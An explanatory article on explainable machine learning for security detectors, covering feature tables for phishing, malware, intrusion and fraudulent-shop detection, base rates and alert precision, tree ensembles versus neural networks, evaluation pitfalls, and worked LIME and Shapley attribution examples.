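# Explainable AI in cybersecurity: explaining detectors of phishing, malware, intrusions and fraudulent websites

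## Detectors, feature tables and explanations: the basic ideas

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is a family of methods for showing people why a machine-learning model produced a given output. In cybersecurity the model is usually a detector, which gives each web address, file or network connection a score for how malicious it appears. An analyst then decides how to respond to high-scoring items, for example by blocking a website, disconnecting a laptop from the network or dismissing the alert. The explanation should help with that decision by showing which properties of the item raised or lowered its score. Research on the subject has grown quickly. In their survey, *SoK*, Nadeem, Vos and colleagues (2022) counted 42 articles on explainability, learning and cybersecurity for 2015 and more than 2,600 for 2021.

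### One flagged shop

A hypothetical online shop sells discounted shoes at an address ending in .store. It has a tidy template, a working checkout and a row of social media logos. An honest shop that opened last month can look exactly like this, and so can a fraudulent shop, which takes payment for goods that never arrive.

A program visits the shop's address, looks up the domain's registration record and turns what it finds into a row of numbers. Each number is a feature, one measured property of the shop. Data with one row per item and one column per feature are called tabular data. The columns below are based on some of the features designed for the fraudulent-shop detector in *BEYOND PHISH* (Bitaab, Cho and colleagues, 2023), but the values are made up.

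| Shop | Domain age (days) | Registered for (years) | Cheap address ending | Facebook link | Script tags | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged shop | 41 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 24 | unknown |
| Past example A | 4,900 | 10 | 0 | 1 | 12 | legitimate |
| Past example B | 95 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 27 | fraudulent |

A 1 under "cheap address ending" means yes. Under "Facebook link", 1 means a link to a real business profile, 0 means a link that leads elsewhere, and −1 means no link. Script tags mark pieces of program code in the page. The values are invented but consistent with data from Bitaab and colleagues, in which the domains of fraudulent shops were two years old on average and those of legitimate shops were thirteen.

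The detector turns the flagged shop's row into a score, here 0.93 on a scale from 0 to 1. The detector's operator has chosen a threshold, say 0.80, and every item that scores above it triggers an alert that goes into a queue. When an analyst opens the alert, the screen shows the score, the row and perhaps a computed explanation that attributes most of the score to the domain being new. The analyst can ask the hosting company to take the shop down, pass the case to a colleague, or close it as a false alarm.

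Whether a young domain is a good enough reason to flag a shop depends on how many legitimate shops have one. Mia and Pritom (2025), in *Explainable but Vulnerable*, used a set of 1,140 shops. A young-domain marker was on for 504 of the 579 fraudulent shops (87%) and 86 of the 561 legitimate ones (15%). The marker is useful evidence, but an analyst who learns that it accounts for nearly all of a score of 0.93 has a reason to look further before shutting down the shop, which the score alone would not provide.

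### What detectors learn, and how they err

Mia and Pritom cover four detection tasks, all with tabular data. Phishing detectors look for web pages that imitate a trusted brand to steal passwords or card numbers. Malware detectors score files for harmful software. Intrusion detectors score network connections or log records for signs of a break-in or misuse of a system. Detectors of fraudulent websites look for sites like the invented shop, which copy no particular brand and are meant to take customers' money more than their passwords. Tools built to catch phishing can miss these sites. Bitaab and colleagues found that Google Safe Browsing, a widely used blocklist for phishing and malware, caught under 1% of the fraudulent sites in their study.

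In all four tasks, a detector learns from labelled examples, which are rows for which someone has already established the right answer. Training adjusts the model until its scores match the labels as closely as possible. The developers then test it on rows they did not use in training. A malicious item above the threshold is a true positive, a benign item above it is a false positive, and a malicious item below it is a false negative, or a miss. The detection rate is the share of malicious items that the detector catches, and the false-positive rate is the share of benign items that it wrongly flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates, so developers often plot one against the other across all thresholds and let the operator pick a point on the curve.

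The *BEYOND PHISH* detector reached a detection rate of 94.88% with a false-positive rate of 2.46% on shops that experts at the security company Palo Alto Networks had labelled by hand. Such results may not hold on other data. Two years later, Bitaab, Karimi and colleagues (2025), in *SCAMMAGNIFIER*, reported detection rates of only 59.3% and 23.25% for two leading detectors of fraudulent shops, including *BEYOND PHISH*.

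### Why most alerts can be false

An analyst who opens an alert wants to know how likely it is to be real. Precision, the share of alerts that are true positives, measures this, but neither rate does. Precision depends heavily on how rare attacks are.

When malicious events are rare, even a detector with low error rates can raise mostly false alerts. Suppose a company's systems produce 1,000,000 events a day and 100 of them are malicious. A detector that catches 99% of malicious events and wrongly flags 1% of benign ones raises 99 true alerts and 9,999 false ones. Of its 10,098 alerts, 99 are correct, a precision of about 1%. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% leaves about 1,000 false alerts and raises precision to 9%.

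In general, write b for the base rate (the share of events that are malicious), d for the detection rate and f for the false-positive rate. Then

precision = b × d / (b × d + (1 − b) × f).

When b is very small, 1 − b is close to 1, and even a small f can be much larger than the first term. Raising d hardly helps, since d cannot exceed 1.

Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument for a small installation with 1,000,000 log records a day, 20 of them left by intruders. He calculated that even a detector that missed nothing would need a false-positive rate as low as 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. He also expected that operators who saw mostly false alarms would soon ignore all alarms. His evidence for this came from power stations, paper mills and ships, because nobody had yet tested it in computer security.

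Tests on real web pages are consistent with this arithmetic. In *PhreshPhish*, Dalton, Pargi and colleagues (2025) set four models to catch 90% of phishing pages and varied the share of phishing in the test data. Precision was between 90% and 97% when 24% of the pages were phishing, but only between 1.5% and 8.9% when the share was 0.05%, which is closer to what a deployed detector may encounter. Accuracy figures from research data sets seldom show this drop because attacks are so common in them. In the four sets that Mia and Pritom used, between 35% and 51% of the rows are malicious.

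Precision is not always as low as in the million-event example. In *SCAMMAGNIFIER*, Bitaab and colleagues ran a detector over 1,155,237 shopping domains, and it flagged 46,746, about 4%. If 4% were also the true share of fraudulent shops, the field-test rates of *BEYOND PHISH* would give a precision of about 62%. Precision can be higher still where earlier filters have already removed many harmless events. According to *GenAI-Driven Threat Detection with Microsoft Security Copilot* (2026), customers at 208 organisations graded 1,088 of one detector's alerts and judged 80.1% of them correct. That detector examines security incidents, in which attacks are presumably much more common than among raw events, and the figure covers only the alerts that customers graded.

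### The people between score and action

At a precision of 1%, a system that blocked everything above the threshold would block about a hundred benign items for each malicious one. This is the basic reason for having a person review alerts before the system acts on them. But analysts' time is scarce. SANS Institute's vendor-sponsored *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (2026) estimates that spending ten minutes on each of 4,500 daily alerts would take nearly 94 full-time analysts. At that rate, the 10,098 alerts in the example would need about 210 analysts, and the 1,099 alerts at the lower false-positive rate would need about 23.

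Organisations handle this work in a security operations centre (SOC), a team that watches over their systems and responds to alerts. Rastogi, Pant and colleagues (2025), in *Too Much to Trust?*, a study with a survey of 248 practitioners and 24 interviews, describe three tiers of analyst:

- Tier 1 does triage, the first sorting of alerts. These analysts check whether an alert is valid, judge how severe it is and escalate what they cannot dismiss.
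- Tier 2 responds to incidents. Its analysts investigate the escalated cases, connect related events and try to establish who or what lies behind them.
- Tier 3 hunts for threats that raised no alert, does forensic work and refines the detection rules.

The invented shop would first go to a Tier 1 analyst, who may have time to read only a short reason for the score. A Tier 3 analyst who wants to know why the detector keeps flagging new but honest shops needs a much more detailed explanation.

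Software now does part of this sorting. *Escalate or Close* (Kisielewicz, Kędziora and Nguyen, 2026) describes pipelines in which a fast model processes all the traffic, closes most of it and escalates the rest to a slower language model or a person. This saves labour, but nobody examines an attack that the fast model closes. In the SANS Institute's *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (2026), which had 444 respondents, 79% of centres used AI or machine-learning tools, but only 36% had built them into a defined workflow.

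### What a wrong decision costs

In December 2024 the games site itch.io went offline because of a phishing report about a single page. *Funko and BrandShield say it wasn’t their fault itch.io was taken offline* (Video Games Chronicle, 2024) gives both sides' accounts. BrandShield, which searches the web for misuse of its clients' brands with what it calls an AI-driven platform, had reported a page that it took for an imitation of a website belonging to the toy company Funko. The site's founder, Leaf Corcoran, described it as a fan page. He removed it and told both the hosting company and the domain registrar. The host closed the case, but he said the registrar never replied and later disabled the whole domain. Funko and BrandShield answered that they had asked for the removal of only that page. On either account, every user lost access to the site until the domain was restored.

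Errors in the other direction can do far more harm. According to *Capita fined £14m for data breach affecting over 6m people* (2025), published by the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, an employee of Capita, a British company that runs pension schemes and other services for its clients, unintentionally downloaded a malicious file on 22 March 2023. A high-priority alert followed within ten minutes, but Capita took 58 hours to quarantine the device, against its own response target of one hour. By then the attacker was established in the network, and went on to copy nearly a terabyte of data, including the personal information of 6.6 million people, before deploying ransomware. The ICO found that Capita's security operations centre was understaffed and had fallen well short of its response targets for at least six months.

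Detection worked at Capita, but the handling of the alert failed. A better explanation might have moved the alert up the queue, though it probably could not have made up for missing staff. Delay also does harm with fraudulent shops. A financial company traced the merchant accounts behind the scams in *SCAMMAGNIFIER* to 14,394 domains. Of these domains, 97.73% lasted less than a year, and heavy payments arrived as early as a day after registration. An analyst who takes a week to be sure about the shoe shop may therefore protect very few of its customers.

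### Reading a model and explaining it afterwards

Some detectors need no separate explanation. A small decision tree might classify a shop as fraudulent if its domain is younger than 180 days and it has no valid social media link, a rule anyone can follow. A linear model, which multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds the results, is almost as easy to read. Nadeem and colleagues call such models white-box and contrast them with black-box models, such as neural networks and large collections of trees, whose calculations are too complex for a person to follow. They also point out that even a simple model becomes a black box if its features are identified only by numbers instead of names.

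The usual reason for using a black box is accuracy, but the strength of that reason depends on the task. In Mia and Pritom's experiments, logistic regression, a linear model, classified 88.3% of shops correctly, against 90.9% for the best neural network. The dataset has only 1,140 shops, so that gap is a handful of test cases, and a readable model looks like a fair choice. For intrusion detection, logistic regression reached 74.6% and a collection of 50 trees reached 86.8%, a twelve-point difference that few operators would give up for a readable model.

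The explanation for a black box has to come from a second calculation, made after training, and is called a post-hoc explanation. One common form is an attribution, which gives each feature a number for its share in the score. For the shoe shop, it might assign +0.35 to the domain age, +0.10 to the Facebook link and −0.02 to the script tags. LIME and SHAP, two widely used methods, compute such numbers by querying the detector with altered versions of the row. A counterfactual explanation instead describes a small change that would have reversed the verdict. For example, if the domain had been four years old, the shop would have scored 0.60 and raised no alert.

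Both of these examples are local explanations, because each concerns a single score. A global explanation describes what the detector relies on across many items, for instance by averaging the size of each feature's attribution over thousands of shops. An analyst resolving an alert mainly needs a local explanation, while a developer checking whether the detector relies on a coincidence in the training data needs a global one. Neither can replace the other, because domain age may be the most important feature overall and still contribute little to the score of a particular shop, if that score came from the shop's links.

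### Three questions about any explanation

**Does it describe the detector?** A post-hoc explanation is an approximation, so it can be wrong even when the detector is right. If the shoe shop's score came mostly from its script tags but the explanation names the domain age, the analyst will waste limited time checking the wrong feature. An explanation can also accurately describe a detector that relies on a bad reason, which is useful because it shows the analyst that flaw.

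**Does it help the analyst?** A list of eighteen attributions may be correct and still slow down an analyst who has ten minutes per alert, or make a wrong score more convincing. Only trials with analysts can show whether an explanation helps, and they are uncommon. Nadeem and colleagues found user studies in only 14% of cases, although most of the work they reviewed aimed to help the models' users.

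**Who could have altered the explanation?** The vendor controls the model, whoever computes the explanation chooses its input data, and the shop's owner controls the page being inspected. Each of them may benefit if the analyst looks in the wrong place.

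## Turning URLs, files and network traffic into a table and training a detector

Someone chose the five columns in the shoe shop's row, and every detector of this kind depends on such choices. An explanation can only include features that the developers computed and kept. Before training, Mia and Pritom dropped unusable features and those closely correlated with others, which cut their phishing table from 50 features to 19. If a dropped feature rises and falls with one that stayed, any credit in an explanation will go to the one that stayed.

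### Phishing: the address and the page

A program can compute some phishing features from the address alone, without opening the page. *URL-Phish* (2025), a public dataset of 111,660 addresses, has 22 such features, including the length of the address, the number of subdomains, the share of digits, the use of HTTPS (an encrypted connection) and the entropy, which measures how varied the characters are. Entropy is the sum of −p × log₂ p over all the different characters, where p is the share of the address that each character makes up. In the invented name bank-login-4471.example, four of the 23 characters are digits, a share of 0.17. Six characters occur twice and eleven occur once, which gives an entropy of 4.0 bits.

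Other features require the page itself. Prasad and Chandra (2024), in *PhiUSIIL Phishing URL (Website)*, offer 235,795 rows with 54 features from the address and the page's source code. Some combine simpler ones, such as a score for how well the page's title matches its address. An invented row might look like this:

| Address length | Digit share | Entropy (bits) | HTTPS | Title matches address | Password field | Label |
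|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | 0.17 | 4.0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | phishing |

The public tables have quirks that a detector can exploit. Judging by Mia and Pritom's counts, all 134,850 legitimate pages in the PhiUSIIL data use HTTPS, but only 49,689 of the 100,945 phishing pages do. A rule that flags every page without HTTPS would catch about half the phishing pages and raise no false alarms. This pattern is unlikely to hold on the open web, and it may be one reason all four of their models exceeded 99% accuracy on this table.

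### Malware: the structure of a program

A Windows program is a file in the Portable Executable format. It opens with headers that tell Windows how to load it, followed by sections of code and data. EMBER, first released in 2018, is a widely used series of datasets that turns such files into rows without running them. Its latest version has more than 3.2 million files from September 2023 to December 2024, and each becomes a row of 2,568 numbers. As Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025), in *EMBER2024*, describe, these numbers come from several parts of the file:

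- Byte statistics count how often each of the 256 possible byte values occurs and how varied the bytes are in different stretches of the file.
- Header fields give the compilation time, the number of sections and the sizes of the memory regions that the program requests.
- Imports are the Windows functions that the program calls, such as the one that copies files.
- String features count 76 kinds of readable text, including web addresses and Bitcoin wallets.
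- Signature features cover the certificates that vouch for the publisher.

Joyce and colleagues print the features of a fictitious file, from which this shortened row comes:

| Size (bytes) | Sections | Readable strings | Bitcoin wallet strings | Entropy of appended data (bits) | Self-signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,782,336 | 12 | 43,473 | 1 | 7.998 | 1 |

The maximum entropy for bytes is 8 bits, so the data at the end of this file are almost certainly compressed or encrypted. Malware often hides its code that way, but ordinary installers also contain compressed data.

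Lists of varying length need another step to fit into a fixed number of columns. For one such list, a record of the tools that built the program, EMBER uses the "hashing trick", which assigns each entry to a column by a formula and adds it there. Unrelated entries can land in the same column, so when an explanation names that column, an analyst cannot tell which entry mattered.

### Intrusions: summaries of connections

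Intrusion detectors often work from flow records, which summarise a network connection by its addresses, ports, protocol, duration, and numbers of packets and bytes, without keeping the content. Many routers export these records in the NetFlow format. Version 5 has a fixed set of fields, while version 9 lets the operator choose them, so two networks may produce different tables from the same traffic.

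| Protocol | Destination port | Duration (s) | Packets sent | Packets received | Bytes sent | Bytes received | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | 443 | 0.84 | 12 | 10 | 1,240 | 5,310 | benign |

The public datasets vary widely in how much they add to this invented row. In *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, Rajhans and Khawarev (2026) used NF-ToN-IoT, which has ten features per flow, and two much wider datasets, UNSW-NB15 and HIKARI-2021. They took 82,332 records with 43 features from UNSW-NB15. One of these features counts recent connections that share a destination address and a source port, so the program that computes it has to store information about earlier traffic. HIKARI-2021 has 555,278 flows of encrypted web traffic, and 83 features remained after they removed addresses, timestamps and other identifiers. Removing these makes sense because a detector could otherwise memorise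 which machines were used for the attacks.

### Fraudulent shops: registration, contact and payment

For shops, a program subtracts the registration date from the date of its visit to get the domain's age. It searches the page for a telephone number, an e-mail address and accepted means of payment, and checks whether the e-mail address belongs to a free provider. It also records whether the site uses HTTPS, although this is weak evidence because certificates are free. Here is the shoe shop again, with some of these columns:

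| Domain age (days) | HTTPS | Phone number | Free e-mail provider | Card payment | Cash on delivery | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | unknown |

A zero under "phone number" can mean that the shop lists none, or that the program failed to find a number inside an image. An analyst who sees this feature in an explanation should check the page. Mia and Pritom kept 12 of the 20 features originally in the shop table.

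### Why security data end up in tables

A table can combine different kinds of evidence, with separate columns for a domain's registration date, the number of script tags on a page and whether the site uses HTTPS. Most of these features also take little computation. This matters for a browser, which has a few hundred milliseconds to check a page before the user notices a delay, and for a network sensor that processes millions of flows a day. Firewalls and routers already log traffic in rows and columns.

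Sometimes researchers have little besides the extracted features to work with. Encryption hides the content of most web traffic, but the sizes, timing and direction of the packets remain visible. Privacy and copyright also make raw data hard to share. Joyce and colleagues could not release the files behind EMBER2024, so they published the feature rows, with code for downloading the files from VirusTotal, which scans files with about 70 antivirus products. Anyone without access to VirusTotal can study only the feature rows.

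### How tree ensembles score a row

The usual detector for such tables is an ensemble of decision trees. A decision tree sends a row through a series of tests, each comparing one feature with a threshold, until the row reaches an end point called a leaf. In a simple tree, the leaf's score is the share of training rows in that leaf that are malicious.

During training, the algorithm chooses each test by trying many features and thresholds and keeping the split that best separates the classes. Gini impurity, a common measure of how mixed a group is, equals 2p(1 − p), where p is the malicious share. It is 0 for a pure group and 0.5 for an even mixture. The shop data, with 579 fraudulent and 561 legitimate shops, start at 0.50. Splitting on the young-domain marker gives one group of 590 shops, 85% of them fraudulent, and another of 550, 14% fraudulent. The weighted average impurity falls to 0.24.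 The algorithm then splits each group again in the same way.

A single deep tree tends to memorise its training data. A random forest reduces this problem by growing many trees, each on a random sample of the rows and with a random choice of features at each split. The forest averages the trees' scores, so their errors partly cancel. If three trees gave the shoe shop 0.95, 0.88 and 0.96, the forest's score would be 0.93.

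Gradient boosting builds its trees one after another, and each new tree corrects the errors of those before it. XGBoost and LightGBM are two widely used programs for this. They score a row as follows:

1. Every row starts from the same value, for example 0, which corresponds to a score of 0.5.
2. The row passes through the first tree and reaches a leaf, which adds a positive or negative number to that value.
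3. Each later tree adds its own number in the same way.
4. A fixed formula turns the total s into a score between 0 and 1: score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)).

If the trees' outputs add up to 2.6 for the shoe shop, its score is again 0.93. Step 4 converts this sum to the score, so a contribution of +0.5 to the sum does not raise the score by 0.5.

During training, the numbers in the leaves come from the remaining errors. For a training row with label y (1 for malicious, 0 for benign) and current score p, the error is y − p. XGBoost gives a leaf the value

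leaf value = sum of (y − p) / (sum of p(1 − p) + λ),

where both sums run over the training rows in the leaf, and λ is a constant that keeps small leaves from making large corrections. Take a leaf with three fraudulent shops and one legitimate shop, all currently at 0.5. The errors add up to 1.0 and so does the first term below the line. With the λ of 0.1 that Mia and Pritom used, the value is 0.91. The program then multiplies it by a learning rate, also 0.1 in their case, so the tree adds only 0.09 to each of these shops.

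Trees suit security tables because a threshold depends only on the order of a feature's values, so domain age in days and file size in bytes need no rescaling. A sequence of tests can also capture combinations, such as a young domain with no phone number, and useless columns do little harm because training rarely selects them. However, models with many trees are hard to read. Mia and Pritom's XGBoost model has 50 trees of at most 16 leaves each. The LightGBM detector that Joyce and colleagues trained on EMBER2024 has 500 trees of up to 64 leaves each, for a total of up to 32,000 leaves.

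Rajhans, who works at Palo Alto Networks, and Khawarev describe tree ensembles as widely deployed in security products. They cite an earlier research paper rather than product documentation, so their claim is weak evidence of what any particular vendor runs.

### Trees against neural networks

On tabular security data, how well a neural network compares with tree models depends on how carefully it is designed and trained. Rajhans and Khawarev report accuracies of 98.1% for XGBoost on phishing addresses and 97.4% on UNSW-NB15, against 85.7% and 77.4% for a neural network. But they tuned the tree models to each dataset, while the network was small and trained for only 20 passes over the data. In Mia and Pritom's experiments on other data, the better of two neural networks beat XGBoost by 0.3 to 0.6 percentage points on phishing, malware and shops, and lost by 0.3 points on intrusions. These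 gaps are too small to decide which model to use.

In larger comparisons, which cover tables from many fields, tree-based models still outperformed deep learning in 2022 (Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux), but by 2025 this was no longer generally true. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) compared 16 models on 51 datasets and found that the best neural networks equalled or beat boosted trees once both were tuned and several versions of the same model were combined (ensembling). *TabICLv2* (Qu, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports that neural networks now match or surpass trees on tables of up to 100,000 rows.

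The current leaders are tabular foundation models. Developers train them in advance on huge numbers of tables, many of them artificial. To score a new row, the model takes in that row together with the labelled training rows and predicts its label, without training on that dataset. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the October 2026 standings on TabArena and on BeyondArena, a newer and more varied benchmark. The scores are Elo ratings, as in chess, so a model with a 400-point lead should win ten comparisons for each one it loses.

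| Model | Type | TabArena, 51 datasets | BeyondArena, 98 classification datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular | foundation model | 1,957 | 1,405 |
| TabPFN-3.5 | foundation model | 1,859 | 1,377 |
| RealMLP, tuned and ensembled | neural network | 1,476 | 1,206 |
| LightGBM, tuned and ensembled | boosted trees | 1,411 | 1,143 |
| CatBoost, tuned and ensembled | boosted trees | 1,400 | 1,169 |
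| XGBoost, tuned and ensembled | boosted trees | 1,359 | 1,109 |
| Random forest, default settings | averaged trees | 1,000 | 889 |

The two columns have different reference points, so only differences within a column are meaningful. TabPFN-3.5 should beat LightGBM about 93% of the time on TabArena and 79% on the BeyondArena datasets.

This lead shrinks or disappears on some kinds of data that are common in security. *Beyond IID* (Purucker, Tschalzev and colleagues, 2026), which introduced BeyondArena, found that the foundation models of early 2026 fell behind tuned trees and neural networks when there were more than 100,000 training rows or when the test rows came from groups absent from training, such as a new hospital. A new customer's network is a similar case. TabPFN-3.5 has since narrowed the gap, but its developer, Prior Labs, still reports in *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) that tuned neural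 networks do better on large tables, grouped data and data in time order. The model accepts up to a million training rows, while EMBER2024 has 2.6 million.

A foundation model is now the natural first choice for a small table like the one with 1,140 shops. Boosted trees remain a sensible default for millions of files or flows, mainly because they take little compute to run and their accuracy is close to the best.

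### When a table is the worse choice

A table leaves out whatever its columns do not measure. Shuffling all the bytes in a program file would stop the program from running but leave its byte histogram unchanged. A phishing page may have an unremarkable address and ordinary code, so that the only sign of fraud is a bank's logo on a domain the bank does not own. Some detectors check for this by identifying the brand a page imitates, from its text or a screenshot, and comparing the page's address with the brand's real ones. Some neural networks read a file's raw bytes, and language models can read a page's text or a script. These approaches avoid choosing features by hand, but usually need more computing per item.

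A language model can also bring such content into a table by turning a text into a fixed-length list of numbers, called an embedding, with each number in its own column. Purucker and colleagues compared 32-number embeddings from a language model with an older method based on word frequencies. The embeddings gave better results in 78% of comparisons on short texts but in only 6% on long texts, so they are not necessarily the better choice for long web pages.

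Handling text well can still improve a model a great deal. Prior Labs reports that the best version of TabPFN-3.5 beat XGBoost in 98% of comparisons on 108 datasets with text columns such as names and addresses. It also beat the strongest conventional neural network in 95% of comparisons on 40 datasets with longer texts or images. These figures don't concern security, but they suggest that a detector that reduces a page to counts of links and scripts may be discarding useful evidence.

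Embeddings make a detector's decisions much harder to explain, because an analyst can check a domain age of 41 days but learns nothing from a value of 0.42 in text dimension 17. Where speed matters, a detector can use the table for all items and run slower content analysis only on the doubtful ones, as in the pipelines that pass difficult alerts to a language model.

### Testing on the past, using in the future

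A detector can do very well in tests and still fail in use. One common cause is a random split, in which the developers shuffle all rows and set some aside for testing. Attackers reuse templates and code, so the training data may contain near-copies of a test item, including some that appeared after it and would not have been available to a detector in use.

Whether a random split is wrong depends on the detector's job. Purucker and colleagues give the example of two people with the same table of payments. One wants to find past frauds among old transactions and can use a random split. The other wants to stop new frauds as they happen and must train on older transactions and test on later ones, or the results will be too optimistic. Most security detectors do the second job. The choice of split can also change which model seems best. On two datasets with grouped rows, Purucker and colleagues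 found that model rankings from unsuitable splits scored only 0.49 and 0.60 for agreement with the correct rankings, where 1 means identical.

In EMBER2024, Joyce and colleagues used a time-ordered test, training a detector on files from the first 52 weeks and testing it on files from the following 12. They also removed near-duplicates within each week. The detector caught 94.48% of the malware at a false-positive rate of 1%, so its performance had declined little in three months. However, the test was easier than real use in one respect. A file counted as malicious if at least five unrelated antivirus products flagged it and as benign if none did, and the test left out the files in between, which are the ones an analyst would most want help with.

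The detector did worse on unfamiliar and evasive malware. Joyce and colleagues tested it on 2,709 files from 75 malware families absent from training, and on 6,315 malicious files that every antivirus product on VirusTotal had initially missed. They measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision across all detection rates and is 1 for a perfect detector. The area was 0.997 on the ordinary test files, 0.899 on the new families and 0.572 on the evasive files.

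Part of this drop occurs because malicious files were rarer in the two harder tests, and precision falls when malicious items are rare. They made up half of the ordinary test files but only about 1% and 2% of the files in the harder tests. The chance that a random malicious file scores higher than a random benign one does not depend on this balance. It fell from 99.7% on ordinary files to 95.4% on the evasive ones, so the detector ranked such pairs wrongly about fifteen times as often. This is a real decline, but a smaller one than the first measure suggests.

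Three months is also short compared with the age of many research datasets. The malware table Mia and Pritom used dates from 2018, and the *Phishing Websites* dataset (Mohammad and McCluskey, 2012) is still available for download. Attackers and honest sites both change their tools in the meantime, which is known as concept drift. The poor field results of *BEYOND PHISH* two years after publication fit this pattern, though the later test also used different shops.

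The balance of classes in the training data affects what a detector's score means. In HIKARI-2021, 6.8% of the flows are attacks, but Rajhans and Khawarev drew equal numbers of attacks and benign flows. Suppose a detector trained on such a sample gives a flow a score of 0.93, and 93% of flows with this score in the balanced data are attacks, which is odds of 13.3 to 1. The full dataset has only 0.073 attacks for each benign flow, so the odds fall to 13.3 × 0.073, or about 0.97 to 1, and the chance that this flow is an attack is 49%. Developers can correct the score this way if they know the true balance, but they often have to guess it. An explanation of the uncorrected score would still account for 0.93, and an analyst could easily take it as support for a near-certain attack.

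## Computing an explanation for one flagged item

An attribution needs a point of comparison. A website's score of 0.90 is higher than an average site's, and the attribution divides the difference among the website's features. For example, a hypothetical site has a young domain (Y), no HTTPS (H) and a login form (L). Its detector uses only these three features and raises an alert above 0.80.

To see how much a feature matters, a program has to find out how the detector would score the site without knowing that feature. Most detectors need a value in every column, so the program fills the gap with values from other sites. These reference rows are the background data. To get the average score when only the young domain is known, for example, the program keeps the site's domain age, copies the other two values from a background site, scores the combined row, and repeats this for every background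 site. Doing the same for all eight combinations gives these averages:

| Known features | none | Y | H | L | Y, H | Y, L | H, L | Y, H, L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.90 |

The difference to divide among the features is 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80. Adding each feature alone, with no others present, gives 0.30 for Y and 0.10 each for H and L. These total 0.50, which leaves 0.30 unexplained. Removing each feature alone from the full row gives 0.60 for Y, 0.20 for H and 0.40 for L. These total 1.20, which is 0.40 too much. Neither total matches because the features work partly in combination, and explanation methods differ in how they divide the joint effect.

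### LIME: a simple model fitted around the item

LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, works with any detector because it needs only the detector's scores. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe the algorithm, which on a table runs as follows:

1. Make altered copies of the item's row by switching off a random selection of its features, for instance by replacing them with background values.
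2. Score every copy with the detector.
3. Give each copy a weight that is larger the closer the copy is to the original row.
4. Fit a linear model to the weighted scores, using at most K features.

The coefficients of the linear model are the explanation. In mathematical terms, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g),

where f is the detector, the sum runs over the altered copies z, and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. The closeness weight is π(z) = exp(−D² / σ²), where D is the distance between the copy and the original and σ controls how fast the weight falls. Ribeiro and colleagues set Ω to rule out any model with more than K features. Testing every choice of K features would take too long, so the program first picks them with the lasso, a form of regression that pushes weak coefficients to zero, and then refits the model with those features alone.

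The invented site has only eight possible copies. Suppose each feature that LIME switches off halves a copy's weight, and take the averages in the table as the detector's outputs. The best linear model then has coefficients of 0.478 for Y, 0.144 for H and 0.278 for L. It gives the site a score of 0.85 instead of the detector's 0.90, because LIME doesn't require the two scores to match. With K = 2, LIME would drop H from the explanation. If all eight copies had equal weight, the coefficients would be 0.425, 0.125 and 0.225, so they depend on σ, which someone has to choose.

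Even a rough explanation of this kind can expose a bad detector. Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a text classifier that distinguished posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words unrelated to either subject, such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. A phishing detector trained on data in which every legitimate page uses HTTPS could rely on HTTPS in the same way.

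### The Shapley value

In 1953 Lloyd Shapley worked out how to divide the winnings of a group of players who achieve more together than alone. Here, the features are the players and the 0.80 is the winnings. The method reveals the features one at a time, records how much each one raises the average score, and repeats this for every possible order. A feature's Shapley value is its average contribution across all orders.

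| Order | Y adds | H adds | L adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y, H, L | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Y, L, H | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| H, Y, L | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| H, L, Y | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| L, Y, H | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| L, H, Y | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| **Average** | **0.433** | **0.133** | **0.233** |

The three values add up to 0.80. The usual formula groups together orders that give the same contribution:

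φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ].

Here φᵢ is the Shapley value of feature i, M is the number of features, and v(S) is the average score when only the features in S are known. The sum runs over every set S that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of features in it. The fraction with the factorials is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. For the young domain,

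φ(Y) = 1/3 × (0.40 − 0.10) + 1/6 × (0.50 − 0.20) + 1/6 × (0.70 − 0.20) + 1/3 × (0.90 − 0.30) = 0.433.

Shapley proved that no other rule has all four of these properties: the shares add up to the total; features that always contribute equally get equal shares; a feature that never changes the score gets zero; and if a score is the sum of two parts, each feature's share is the sum of its shares in the parts. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built SHAP on this result and showed that LIME and five other methods also produce explanations that are sums over features. The proof determines how to divide the total only once v is chosen. The person computing the explanation must choose v, and Sarpong and Commey (2026) stress in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that this choice matters.

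The Shapley value splits each joint effect equally among the features involved. Alone, Y adds 0.30 and L adds 0.10, but together they add 0.60, so 0.20 comes from the combination and each gets 0.10. A further 0.10 appears only when all three features are present, and each gets a third. The total for Y is therefore 0.30 + 0.10 + 0.033 = 0.433. Nearly a third of this depends on the other features, but an analyst cannot see that from the total alone. *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) proposed an extension, SHAP interaction values, which lists such pair effects separately.

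### What the analyst may conclude

The domain's young age accounts for 54% of the rise in this site's score relative to the background sites, which is a good reason to look up the registration record first.

The three numbers are shares of a score, so they do not show that the young domain makes the site fraudulent, or that it is a symptom of fraud in this case. Honest new shops have young domains too. Sarpong and Commey note that attributions can be read as causal statements only under assumptions about how the data arose, which researchers rarely state and which hold even less often.

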